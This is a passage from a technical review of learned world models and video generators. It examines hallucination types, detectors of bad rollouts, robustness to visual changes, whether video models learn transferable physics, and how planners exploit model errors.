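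The label "kinematic" also goes somewhat beyond the result. A model that continued the current velocity would have an iKCE of zero, but DreamerV3's was about 180 times the simulator's over 16 steps and about 30 times over 64. The researchers trace part of this high score to a jump in the first step or two of imagination, after which the motion is smooth and lacks the sharp spikes that footfalls produce in the simulator. They base their diagnosis on the lack of response to friction, not on the absolute score. The test therefore supports the narrower claim that imagined walking does not respond to friction in the one body and one family of models tested.

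As supporting evidence, Schäfer and colleagues cite work by Zhai and colleagues on a driving benchmark. A small network that received only the car's own motion predicted the car's path with an average error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for a planner that used cameras. Zhai and colleagues attributed this to the benchmark, while Schäfer and colleagues see it as a sign that such planners do little more than extrapolate. The result is consistent with both interpretations, and it concerns path prediction, not rollouts from a world model.

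The kinematic diagnosis is compatible with compounding error, since ignoring friction is one way to make e large on slippery ground. But the diagnosis does affect the choice of remedy. A common precaution, which Schäfer and colleagues trace to a 2019 method called MBPO, is to use only short rollouts that start from real states. This gives errors less time to grow, but it doesn't teach the model how ice behaves.

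### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that world models hallucinate mainly in regions of states and actions that the training data cover too thinly. To test this, they built MMBench2, a dataset with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects with robot arms, navigation and arcade games. Every video comes with the true actions and rewards, and every task has a working simulator. The recordings mix expert behaviour, deliberately disturbed expert behaviour, random actions and human play.

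Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept ten back as unseen. The model largely follows the design of Dreamer 4. They trained the encoder and decoder first and then froze them. The predictor starts from random noise and refines it into the next latent state over several small steps. Hansen and Wang link each part of this process to a type of hallucination.

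**Perceptual hallucination** happens before the model predicts anything. The encoder and decoder turn an unfamiliar image into a more familiar one. For example, they may reproduce a new maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a training maze. A planner would then search for a route through the wrong maze.

In **action-marginalized hallucination**, the model's predictions depend little on the action. For example, a Push-T model might always predict the expert's next move, whatever action it is given. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among recordings. They count the actions as ignored if the prediction error is then less than 1.1 times the error with the correct actions.

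**Scene-diverging hallucination** appears over several steps, when the rollout includes an event that can't happen. In one example from Pong, a ball that has just left play jumps back onto the court. The term is narrower than compounding error, which can also produce a scene that is physically possible but slightly out of place.

A mistake in an early stage affects all later ones. If the encoder has replaced the maze walls with incorrect ones, even a perfect predictor will give wrong forecasts, and training the predictor further won't restore the right walls.

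### Signals that warn of a bad rollout

A planner could avoid some of these errors by detecting when its model is unreliable. Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals that don't require extra training or knowledge of the true future.

- The *round-trip residual* measures how much a predicted latent state changes when the decoder turns it into an image and the encoder turns that image back into a latent state. If the prediction contains something the decoder can't draw properly, the state comes back different.
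- *Flow instability* measures how much the predictor's estimate of the next latent state still moves during the second half of the refinement steps. An estimate that hasn't settled suggests that the current scene and action gave the predictor little guidance.
- *Inter-seed variance* measures how much the predictions differ when the predictor starts from different random noise. Hansen and Wang interpret this as epistemic uncertainty, though in an environment with real randomness an accurate model's predictions should differ too.

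All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so the researchers divide each by the typical amount of motion.

The signals were tested on about 9,000 video clips that the model hadn't trained on, each 24 frames long. Each rollout was scored by how much closer it came to the true video than simply repeating the last real frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this score, meaning that higher signals tended to accompany worse rollouts.

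That is a strong relationship, but the clips all came from the 200 training tasks, so it shows that the signals can be used to find weak spots within familiar tasks. For the unseen tasks, Hansen and Wang report only averages. Before any adaptation, the round-trip residual was 3.9 on the ten unseen tasks and 1.3 on ten familiar ones. The signal is therefore higher on unfamiliar tasks, but these averages don't show whether it can be used to pick out the bad rollouts within an unfamiliar task.

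A rollout can also score badly for reasons unrelated to coverage, because a repeated frame is hard to beat when almost nothing moves. Hansen and Wang measured how well each signal identifies clips where the rollout loses to the repeated frame, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.93. The signals had a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion.

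### Adding data where the model is weak

If thin coverage causes hallucination, better coverage should reduce it. Hansen and Wang first tested this without collecting new data, by continuing training with every task weighted equally. Long Atari games had dominated the training set, and the 20 tasks with the most video had supplied 26% of all frames, while the 20 with the least had supplied 0.7%. In the cleanest comparison, two models received the same number of extra training steps and the same rebalanced encoder training, but only one also had its predictor's data rebalanced. That model's rollout quality improved by 0.88 decibels, compared with 0.42 for the other, and it was noticeably more sensitive to actions.

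Hansen and Wang then collected new data for the ten unseen tasks, with 50 trajectories per task from each of five sources. In the curiosity source, the model simulated candidate trajectories and the agent carried out the one with the highest round-trip residual, so that it recorded the situations the model handled worst. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each source, along with data from ten familiar tasks, and planned with each copy using the cross-entropy method. In the table, positive rollout values mean the model predicts better than repeating a frame would. Planning scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent acting at random scores 0.118.

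| New data | Rollout quality (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Without any data from the new tasks, planning worked more than twice as well as acting at random. Curiosity-driven exploration raised the score to about 90% of that achieved with expert or human data. It didn't require anyone who could do the task, which would be useful for a robot in a new environment. However, each score is based on only three episodes per task, or 30 in all, so small differences between scores may be noise.

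The rows for random actions and for doing nothing are harder to reconcile with the theory. Both kinds of data made the model's predictions far more accurate but made planning worse than it was with no new data. Hansen and Wang explain that random behaviour doesn't guarantee broad coverage and that tasks take place in a narrow part of the state space. The planner's design may also contribute, because its search starts from actions generated by a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. If fine-tuning also trained that policy on the new recordings, the policy would have learned to act at random or do nothing, giving the search a worse starting point. Expert recordings would improve the starting point in the same way, so the planning scores don't measure the world model alone.

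Comparing familiar and unseen tasks also suggests that hallucination and planning performance are only weakly related. Before fine-tuning, the model's rollouts beat a repeated frame by 4.2 decibels on the ten familiar tasks but fell short of it by 12.5 on the ten unseen ones. Yet its planning score was 0.256 on the familiar tasks and 0.276 on the unseen ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, since acting at random also scores lower on the familiar set (0.083). Even so, one might have expected such a large gap in prediction quality to lower the planning score on the unseen tasks.

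### Is coverage the main cause?

There is good evidence that data matter. More balanced data improved predictions without changing the model's design, and 50 trajectories per task turned useless rollouts into fairly accurate ones. The comparison of encoders is also consistent with this. On images from unseen tasks, the model's own encoder and decoder reached a reconstruction quality of about 17 decibels, while Wan 2.1 VAE, a ready-made alternative trained on far more data, reached about 37. After fine-tuning on the new tasks, the model's own encoder and decoder reached 38.

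Hansen and Wang used only one architecture for their world model, at one size, so their results don't establish that coverage matters more than design. In Nam and colleagues' AnyGoal tests, image-based models trained on the same task differed widely on Avoid-T, so the structure a model learns also matters.

The two explanations are partly compatible. The combinations that AnyGoal tests are rare or missing in the training data, so one can call them coverage gaps. But how much data a model needs to fill such a gap depends on whether it has learned which variables matter, so one can't judge from the data alone whether coverage is sufficient.

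Hansen and Wang say it is an open question whether their findings apply to models with billions of parameters or to real robots, which have noisy sensors and see only part of their surroundings. Targeted data collection would be more expensive outside simulation, since an agent that seeks out the situations its model predicts worst may break things.

### Changed colours, sizes and shapes

People can collect data for a new task only if they notice that it is new. Changing just the look of a familiar task can make a planner fail, as Maes and colleagues found on Push-T. They tested LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM (which Sobal and colleagues used in their maze experiments), all trained on expert recordings. When the starts and goals came from such recordings, planning with these models succeeded 94%, 92% and 78% of the time respectively.

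For the robustness tests, the researchers took starts and goals from recordings of random movement, which already differed from training. They then changed one other property at a time. The row with nothing else changed is therefore the right baseline for the other rows. The numbers are success rates in per cent.

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
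| Colour of the dot | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the T | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Size of the dot | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Size of the T | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Shape of the dot | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Shape of the T | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

A new background colour reduced the success rates of LeWorldModel and PLDM from about half to 6%, although colour has no effect on how the T moves. A model that had separated appearance from physics would have predicted just as well with the new colour. Across many background colours, LeWorldModel did well near white, the original colour, and on greens, which match the target, but failed on strong reds, blues and purples. The researchers suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between objects and background.

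An object's size and shape affect both the image and the physics. A larger dot touches the T sooner, and a block of another shape turns differently when pushed. These rows therefore can't show whether the encoder or the predictor failed. PLDM's result with a differently shaped dot is the only clear exception to the general decline, and Maes and colleagues don't explain it.

DINO-WM's success rate appears to change less than the other models' when colours change. This may be because its encoder is pretrained, but its rate was only 20% to begin with, so it could not fall far. The percentages in the changed conditions are also consistent with only 50 attempts each. If so, a model with a true success rate of 20% could easily score anywhere from 10% to 30%, and most differences between the models in those conditions could be due to chance.

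### Accurate predictions and failed plans

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel and PLDM on four sets of 256 trajectories each: expert recordings from the training set, expert recordings held back from training, random movement, and random movement with colours, shapes, sizes and other properties all altered. Average prediction error grew with distance from the training data, but within each set the errors for successful and failed plans overlapped, so prediction error did little to distinguish them.

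A planner needs a model that ranks its options correctly, which average error can fail to measure. Suppose plan A would end 2 units from the goal and plan B would end 5 units away. If a model predicts 5 for A and 8 for B, it is off by 3 both times, but the planner still picks A. With predictions of 2 for A and 1 for B, the average error is only 2, yet the planner picks B, the worse plan. Errors in details that don't affect the task can also raise the average without leading to a worse choice.

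Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs drive the failures more than the size of the prediction error does. The overlap alone doesn't prove this, because an unfamiliar input presumably has to cause failure through some error in encoding, prediction or scoring, and an average over the trajectory may hide the error that matters. But the overlap does mean that Hansen and Wang's warning signals need a further test, since a signal that tracks rollout error across clips may still predict poorly which plan will fail.

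### Where in an image the errors are

An average over the whole image can also hide an error in one small area. Alrasheed and colleagues studied this with frozen DINO-WM models in Wall and in a maze called PointMaze. These models divide each image into 196 patches and predict features for each patch. After a single step, the 20% of patches that a detector rated most suspicious contained about a third of the total error. Deep into a rollout, the same share of patches contained more than 80%. In one PointMaze example, by step 17 the imagined agent was in a part of the maze that the real agent never visited.

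The MEND detector is a separate network trained only on real transitions. In training, it receives the current state and a real next latent state with random noise added, and it learns which way to move each patch to undo the noise. When it receives a world model's prediction, it suggests large movements for the patches that look wrong. It separated good predictions from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.80 (chance is 0.5) on Wall but only 0.69 on PointMaze. It located errors better on PointMaze, with a precision-recall score of 0.87, against 0.71 on Wall and 0.50 for random guessing.

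MEND checks whether a predicted state could follow from the current one under some action, without considering which action the agent took. It can therefore miss action-marginalized hallucinations. If the agent commands a dot to go right and the model predicts that it goes left, MEND may not flag the error, because the predicted scene is possible under a different action. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried a detector that infers the action from the two states and compares it with the real one, but it did no better than chance (0.49). They expect action checks to be more useful in environments with randomness.

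The same network can nudge a prediction towards a more plausible state. This improved nearly every one-step prediction, but only slightly, reducing the average error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. In longer rollouts on Wall, the network had to repeat the correction at every step, and by the ninth step this reduced the error by 3.5%. The correction can't repair a prediction that is plausible but wrong, because the predicted scene doesn't show which possible future is the real one. Alrasheed and colleagues have not yet tested whether the corrections lead to better plans.

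## Whether large video models learn physical laws that transfer

Most of the world models discussed so far were trained on a few tasks, with at most a few hundred hours of recordings. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo train on far more footage, and some researchers expect these models to learn from it how the physical world works in general. According to *A Survey* (2025), OpenAI's technical report on Sora, "Video Generation Models as World Simulators", stresses the potential of such models to simulate the physical world. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that video models learn physical principles "purely from observing massive video datasets". Its example is Veo-3, which can generate a video of a basketball bouncing downstairs in keeping with gravity and the conservation of momentum.

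Sceptics think that a video model predicts a new scene by imitating similar scenes from its training, not by applying physical laws. Zidan and colleagues conclude that current models capture regularities that tend to agree with physics, such as objects falling down, but don't enforce physical laws. A generated video of a basketball bouncing realistically is consistent with either explanation, because the training footage probably includes many bouncing balls. In a scene unlike any in the training data, however, a model that has learned the relevant law should still predict correctly, whereas one that imitates should drift towards the nearest familiar case.

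### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

It is hard to tell whether a scene is new to a model trained on internet video. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by simulating videos of coloured balls in two dimensions. They trained video models from scratch on only these videos, except for a pretrained component that compresses the images. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling along a curve. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to infer the balls' speeds, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video.

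When speeds and sizes were within the training range, more data and larger models both helped. For a ball moving at constant speed, the average velocity error fell from 0.022 for a model with 22.5 million parameters trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for one with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos. That is close to the lowest possible error, because measuring speeds in the true videos gives an error of 0.010.

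Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times higher than inside it. In the terms used earlier, this test involves a new value. It also involves a very simple law, since the ball only has to keep moving as it did in the first three frames. More training data did not steadily reduce the error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, respectively. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

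The direction of the errors supports the sceptics. In another experiment, the training balls moved either slowly (1.0 to 1.25) or fast (3.75 to 4.0). When the first frames showed a ball moving at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two training ranges. With a narrower gap between the ranges, the model mostly kept the right speed. Adding some of the missing speeds also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same. For collisions, the researchers left blocks of speed combinations out of the training data. Errors were small when training examples surrounded the missing block, but large when the block lay beyond them.

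Optimists can reasonably reply to these results that an agent may not need a model that has learned the physical law. If a model predicts well wherever training examples surround the new case, enough footage might surround most everyday situations. Kang and colleagues doubt that footage can cover enough situations for robots, because speeds, joint positions, camera angles, backgrounds and goals all vary at once, and the number of combinations is enormous. Part of the dispute is therefore about how densely video covers the situations an agent will meet.

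### Familiar objects in new groups

The models handled new combinations of objects better than new speeds. Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulated two-dimensional world in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 groups. The researchers kept ten groups for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos per group. People then judged which generated videos broke the laws of physics.

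| Training groups | Parameters (millions) | Implausible videos, familiar groups | Implausible videos, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 89.5 | 3% | 24% |

Scale clearly helped here. But the six groups in the first row already included every type of interaction between two objects. Learning how each pair interacts would have given a model most of what it needed for the new groups, yet two thirds of the videos from the model trained on those six groups were implausible.

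The improvement from 67% to 10% could mean that the model learned more general rules, or that the test groups became more similar to the training groups. With 60 groups in training, every test group has at least seven training groups that differ from it by a single object. Kang and colleagues conclude that builders should increase the variety of the training data rather than the amount. The table can't separate the effects of variety and amount, because the number of videos grew along with the number of groups, but the experiment with missing speeds supports their advice.

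The models could also combine familiar events in some simple cases. After training on videos in which either a blue square or a red ball moved while the other stayed still, a model correctly generated both moving at once. Another model, trained on separate videos of balls colliding and a ball bouncing off a wall, could generate the two events in sequence.

### Which features decide the match

If a model imitates similar examples, some features must count more than others toward similarity. Kang and colleagues measured this by training a model on red balls and blue squares and then showing it a blue ball. Right after the given frames, the ball turned into a blue square. The model kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind. When colour competed with size, the model kept the colour in all 202 tests. Comparing each pair of features showed that colour had the strongest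 influence, followed by size, velocity and shape.

This order is bad for predicting motion, since colour doesn't affect how a ball rolls. It may also be related to the Push-T results, where a new background colour made planners fail. However, colour and shape always went together in training, so the data didn't indicate which one to keep. A large generator's training footage surely includes blue balls. The experiment shows how a small model resolves an ambiguity, but it doesn't measure how often a large one faces it.

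Another test used slow balls, though the model had trained only on fast ones. Half of the training videos were mirrored so that balls moved in both directions. In the videos it generated, a slow ball moving right sometimes reversed after the first frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that a mirrored training video was the closest match. But a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left, so the match must have depended on something else, perhaps the ball's position.

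### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Kang and colleagues used wrong predictions to show that a model hadn't learned a physical law, but a model can also predict almost perfectly without having learned the law. Johannes Kepler, for example, could predict where planets would be from the shape of their orbits, but only Isaac Newton's laws explained those orbits and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws or, like Kepler, can predict orbits without them. Their network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters, and it reads sequences of planets' coordinates instead of video.

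They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. On solar systems outside the training set, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Then they tested what else it could do with that knowledge:

1. They fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on each planet instead of its next position, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.
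2. They fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems.
3. They searched for a short formula that would reproduce its answers from the two masses and the distance. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².
4. They repeated the search on five separate samples of solar systems. Each gave a different formula, such as cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was close to Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

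The odd formulas probably deserve less weight than they usually get. A search for a short formula will return something strange whenever the network's predictions are poor, so five different formulas don't prove that the network applies five different laws. The test may also require information that the orbits barely contain. The simulation leaves out the pull of planets on each other, so a light planet's path around its sun hardly depends on its own mass. But the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so the network would struggle to predict the force even if it had learned the dynamics perfectly. This objection applies less to our solar system, where the 1% of known forces could in principle reveal each planet's mass.

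Vafa and colleagues also use a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a model on many small invented tasks and examine how it fills in the cases it wasn't given. A model that organises its knowledge around the true state should treat inputs with the same state alike and be able to tell apart inputs with different states. The orbit model did poorly on this test too, giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

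When the researchers fine-tuned models of the board game Othello to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. This suggests that the models had kept what they needed for their training task of predicting a legal next move. Models that scored better on the probe also did better at new tasks, such as predicting which player had more pieces. The errors would affect an agent only when it used the model for something other than the original prediction task.

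### Driving a nail with a book

None of these experiments used a large generator trained on real footage. In *TAILOR*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested several such generators on 80 everyday tasks that require a tool. Each task comes with one regular tool, two unconventional tools that have the properties the task needs, and two impossible tools that lack them. A hammer is the regular tool for driving in a nail, and a heavy book is an unconventional one. A sponge is an impossible tool for cutting a carrot.

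In the predictive setting, the prompt is a question about what will happen if someone uses the tool, and it doesn't include the answer. Three people rated each video with a checklist. The table shows interaction accuracy as a percentage. This measure covers whether the object ends up in the right state, whether the tool works as its properties allow, and whether the motion is plausible.

| Video model | Regular | Unconventional | Impossible |
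|---|---|---|---|
| Veo-3.1 | 80 | 47 | 42 |
| Sora-2 | 72 | 49 | 45 |
| Wan-2.2 | 51 | 28 | 30 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 47 | 34 | 20 |

Scores from an automatic judge were mostly lower but showed the same decline, for example from 63% to 40% to 36% for Sora-2. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised templates such as "knife and carrot" and don't reason about properties such as sharpness. Some failures fit this explanation, such as one in which a sponge cuts the carrot as a knife would.

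Other scores make the cause less certain. Sora-2's instruction adherence, which measures whether the right objects appear with the right properties, fell from 83% with regular tools to 53% with unconventional ones. If the book is missing from the video or looks soft, a viewer can't tell whether the model has learned that a book can drive in a nail. A second set of prompts described the correct outcome, so the models didn't have to predict it. This made little difference to the video models, with Sora-2 scoring 70%, 46% and 47%. The models therefore have trouble drawing an unusual event even when the prompt describes it, as well as trouble predicting the result.

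### The same fall from another angle

Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026), in *CRONOS*, used a photorealistic game engine to make videos of objects falling off an edge, colliding, or rolling behind another object and reappearing. They kept the type of event fixed and changed one factor at a time: the camera angle, the surroundings, the object's colour or other surface features, or the object itself. They call the ability to cope with such changes counterfactual physical consistency, where "counterfactual" means only that one feature of the scene has changed.

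Each model received either one frame or five and generated the rest. Because these frames don't determine the outcome, the researchers rendered three physically possible versions of each sequence and compared the generated video with the closest one. A video counted as a success only if it passed every check, including those for a stable background, stable objects and plausible physics.

| Model | Frames given | Physical plausibility (0 to 1) | Success rate |
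|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 1 | 0.91 | 36% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 5 | 0.92 | 30% |
| Cosmos2.5, 2 billion parameters | 5 | 0.71 | 23% |
| Wan2.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 20% |
| Cosmos2.5, 14 billion parameters | 5 | 0.67 | 14% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 6% |

The best success rate was 36%, but a video could fail for reasons other than wrong physics. For example, Cosmos3-Super rarely failed the plausibility check, but objects changed their appearance in about half of its videos of falls and collisions. The two newest models, Cosmos3-Super and MiniMax-H3, seem to be much better at physics than the older ones. However, their plausibility scores come from an automatic judge, and the human raters who checked the benchmark's measures didn't see videos from the most recent models.

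To measure consistency, Begiristain and colleagues compared the effect of changing the scene with the effect of running the model again from different random noise:

```
sensitivity = average quality difference when one factor changes
              ÷ average quality difference when only the random noise changes
```

A value above 1 means the change has a larger effect than chance variation. Most models handled a change of colour fairly well. A new camera angle affected quality considerably in every model, although an object falls the same way wherever the camera is. This is hard to explain if a model first computes the motion in three dimensions and then renders it.

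Sensitivity compares the quality of videos, not the motion in them, so a model could show the same event with two different falling motions and still score well. CRONOS shows that these models depend on irrelevant features, but it is weaker evidence of how they handle situations that are new to them, because we don't know which camera angles were rare in the training footage. CRONOS covers only open models, and the closed models in TAILOR date from 2025, so neither benchmark shows what the best closed systems can do now.

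### Larger models and built-in structure

The two Cosmos2.5 models allow a rare comparison of size within one family. The larger model, with seven times more parameters, succeeded less often, mainly because its backgrounds were less stable. Physical plausibility hardly changed, and human raters slightly preferred the larger model's motion. The comparison gives no sign that size damages physical knowledge, but the extra parameters didn't add much either. Cosmos3-Super improved on both models, but it has a different architecture and training data, and nobody has separated the effects of these changes.

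Some researchers build part of the physics into the model instead of relying on it to learn everything from data. Vafa and colleagues point out that in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. The data were evidently sufficient for a network with the right structure. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes a model that represents a scene as objects in three-dimensional space. When the researchers removed the ground, which never happened in training, the model continued to generate consistent motion, while a version of Cosmos fine-tuned for the comparison often left the objects hanging in the air. When the scene contained several objects, Cosmos merged them into one lump. The researchers chose these examples and gave no success rate for them, but one would expect such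 failures from a model that works only with flat images.

### Evidence that knowledge transfers

Video world models that respond to actions offer the optimists better evidence. In *Worldscape-MoE*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one video model to follow camera movements, robot arm commands and the positions of human finger joints. They argue that all three kinds of control act on the same world, so learning from one should help with the others. The model has a shared part that processes every training example and a specialised part for each kind of control.

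Fang and colleagues compared this design with a model that trained on the same mixture but had no specialised parts. The average score rose from 0.687 to 0.756 on camera control and from 61.9 to 62.8 on a benchmark for robot arms, and the videos of hands came closer to real ones. These gains show that separating the controls is better than forcing them all through the same network, but not that learning about hands helps with robot arms. Testing that would require training the same model on robot arms alone, and none of the three main comparisons includes such a model.

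The evidence for new situations consists of selected examples. In some, robot arms that appeared only in simulated training data handle furniture in realistic rooms. In others, hand control works in unfamiliar scenes. The examples show that transfer can happen, but not how often. They are also consistent with both sides of the dispute, because the model started from a pretrained video generator that had probably learned from footage of many rooms and hands.

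Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of transfer in *SolarWM*, from short videos to long ones. They collected 1.43 million clips from ten datasets and adapted existing generators into four camera-controlled models with 5 to 33 billion parameters. After training on five-second sequences, the models can continue a video for minutes or hours, which is impressive given how quickly errors can build up in a rollout.

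The training method explains part of this. In the last of three stages, the model trains on videos it generated itself, so it learns to continue from its own slightly flawed frames. The objective in this stage rewards videos that resemble those of a reference model, but doesn't compare each continuation with what really happened next. A rollout can therefore stay sharp and coherent for an hour while showing a place that doesn't exist, which is fine for a game but not for a robot that must navigate a real building. Moving a camera through a landscape also requires mostly geometry, and an hour of such video may contain no collisions.

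### When a convincing video shows the wrong response

Suppose a cup stands near the edge of a table, and a robot can either push it or leave it alone. A video model shows the cup falling and breaking in both cases. The fall looks realistic, so people who rate each video separately will give both high marks. They will notice the mistake only if they compare the videos with what actually happens when the robot leaves the cup alone.

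A model can produce realistic video without responding correctly. Hansen and Wang's warning about ignored actions concerned models that receive an action at every step, whereas most video generators receive only text and images. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model has learned the dynamics, or only because the prompt said it would. The prompts in CRONOS describe the intended motion, so the description may partly explain even a successful video. TAILOR's predictive prompts don't state the outcome, so they better test whether a model can predict it.

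The camera-control results for Worldscape-MoE show how an average can hide the difference. Fang and colleagues report that it had the highest overall score of the eleven models they compared, but that score is the mean of six measures, and only trajectory accuracy checks whether the camera followed the requested path.

| Model | Mean of all six measures | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Worldscape-MoE | 0.756 | 0.630 |
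| VideoX-Fun-Wan | 0.744 | 0.765 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 0.732 | 0.684 |
| RealCam-I2V | 0.706 | 0.705 |

Worldscape-MoE leads the table because of measures such as consistent brightness and smooth motion, but the other three models follow the commanded camera path more accurately. A camera path is also easy to check because geometry alone determines what the camera should show, whereas the right response to a push also depends on weight and friction.

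## Why choosing among imagined futures can amplify errors

When an agent uses a world model to compare several actions, it chooses the one with the best predicted outcome. An action may rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Researchers call the second case model exploitation. The more actions an agent compares, the more likely at least one is badly overestimated, so a longer search can lead to a worse choice.

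### One safe plan and a hundred tempting ones

Suppose an agent can follow a familiar plan worth 8 or any of a hundred unfamiliar plans, each worth 5. The model's error on the familiar plan has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the model predicts about 8. Its errors on the unfamiliar plans are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Its prediction for any one of these plans is therefore unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high.

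But the agent acts only on the highest prediction. The largest of a hundred draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, so the best-looking unfamiliar plan has a predicted value of about 5 + 2 × 2.5 = 10. The agent chooses it over the familiar plan and gets a value of only 5. The table shows how the number of unfamiliar plans affects the result.

| Unfamiliar plans compared | Highest prediction, on average | Chance that it exceeds 8 | What the plan delivers |
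|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7% | 5 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | almost 100% | 5 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. An agent that stuck to the familiar plan without comparing anything would have received 8.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because similar plans tend to have similar errors. A hundred plans therefore give the agent fewer than a hundred separate chances to go wrong. But if the best plans in one round of a cross-entropy search scored well because of an error, the next round will sample near them, where other plans are likely to benefit from the same error.

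### Planners that lose their own solutions

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens in published world models. After every round of search, they ran the current plan in the simulator to see whether it worked. On Wall, where an agent must go through a door between two rooms, cross-entropy planning with DINO-WM solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds. Its success rate fell to 39% after the standard 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost of its plans kept falling.

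To find out why, the researchers executed 50 of the candidate plans from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did. Presumably, the search had removed most of the plainly bad candidates by then, so model errors accounted for more of the predicted differences among the rest.

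Exploitation was common but not universal in the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. They counted the problems that a planner solved in some round but failed with its final plan. In seven combinations, these made up between 14% and 68% of the problems the planner had solved in any round. In the other six they made up at most 8%, and DINO-WM had none on Push-T or PointMaze.

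The starts and goals came from the models' published evaluations, so the tasks weren't new. The search made the situation unfamiliar by proposing action sequences unlike those in the recordings. Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced losses on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, losses stayed at 16% because nearly all the actions were already within that range and only their combination was unusual.

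*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) examined whether planners that use gradients find a model's errors more efficiently than planners that sample at random, and found little evidence that they do. Every planner in the comparison overestimated its results by a similar amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon and between 2.41 and 2.56 at the longest. The paper attributes this to a value function that was optimistic by design. Because all of these planners search, the comparison can't show how much searching itself contributed.

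### Ranking errors are almost unavoidable

Because a planner depends on how its model ranks the options, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns in reality and Ĵ(π) the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies such that

```
J(π) > J(π′)   but   Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)
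```

The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists when the agent can adjust its policy continuously. If some small change to a policy improves it in the model but makes it worse in reality, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. The only exceptions are when all policies rank the same in the model as in reality, or when every policy scores the same in one of them. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the same argument applies to small changes among them.

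The theorem doesn't say that a planner will find a reversed pair, or that the reversal will matter. The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let δ be the greatest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of next states, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. There can be no reversal in which both sides differ by more than ε if the planning horizon is at most

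```
H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2
```

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. For ε = 1, a model with δ = 0.01 has a safe horizon of 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times more accurate lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold.

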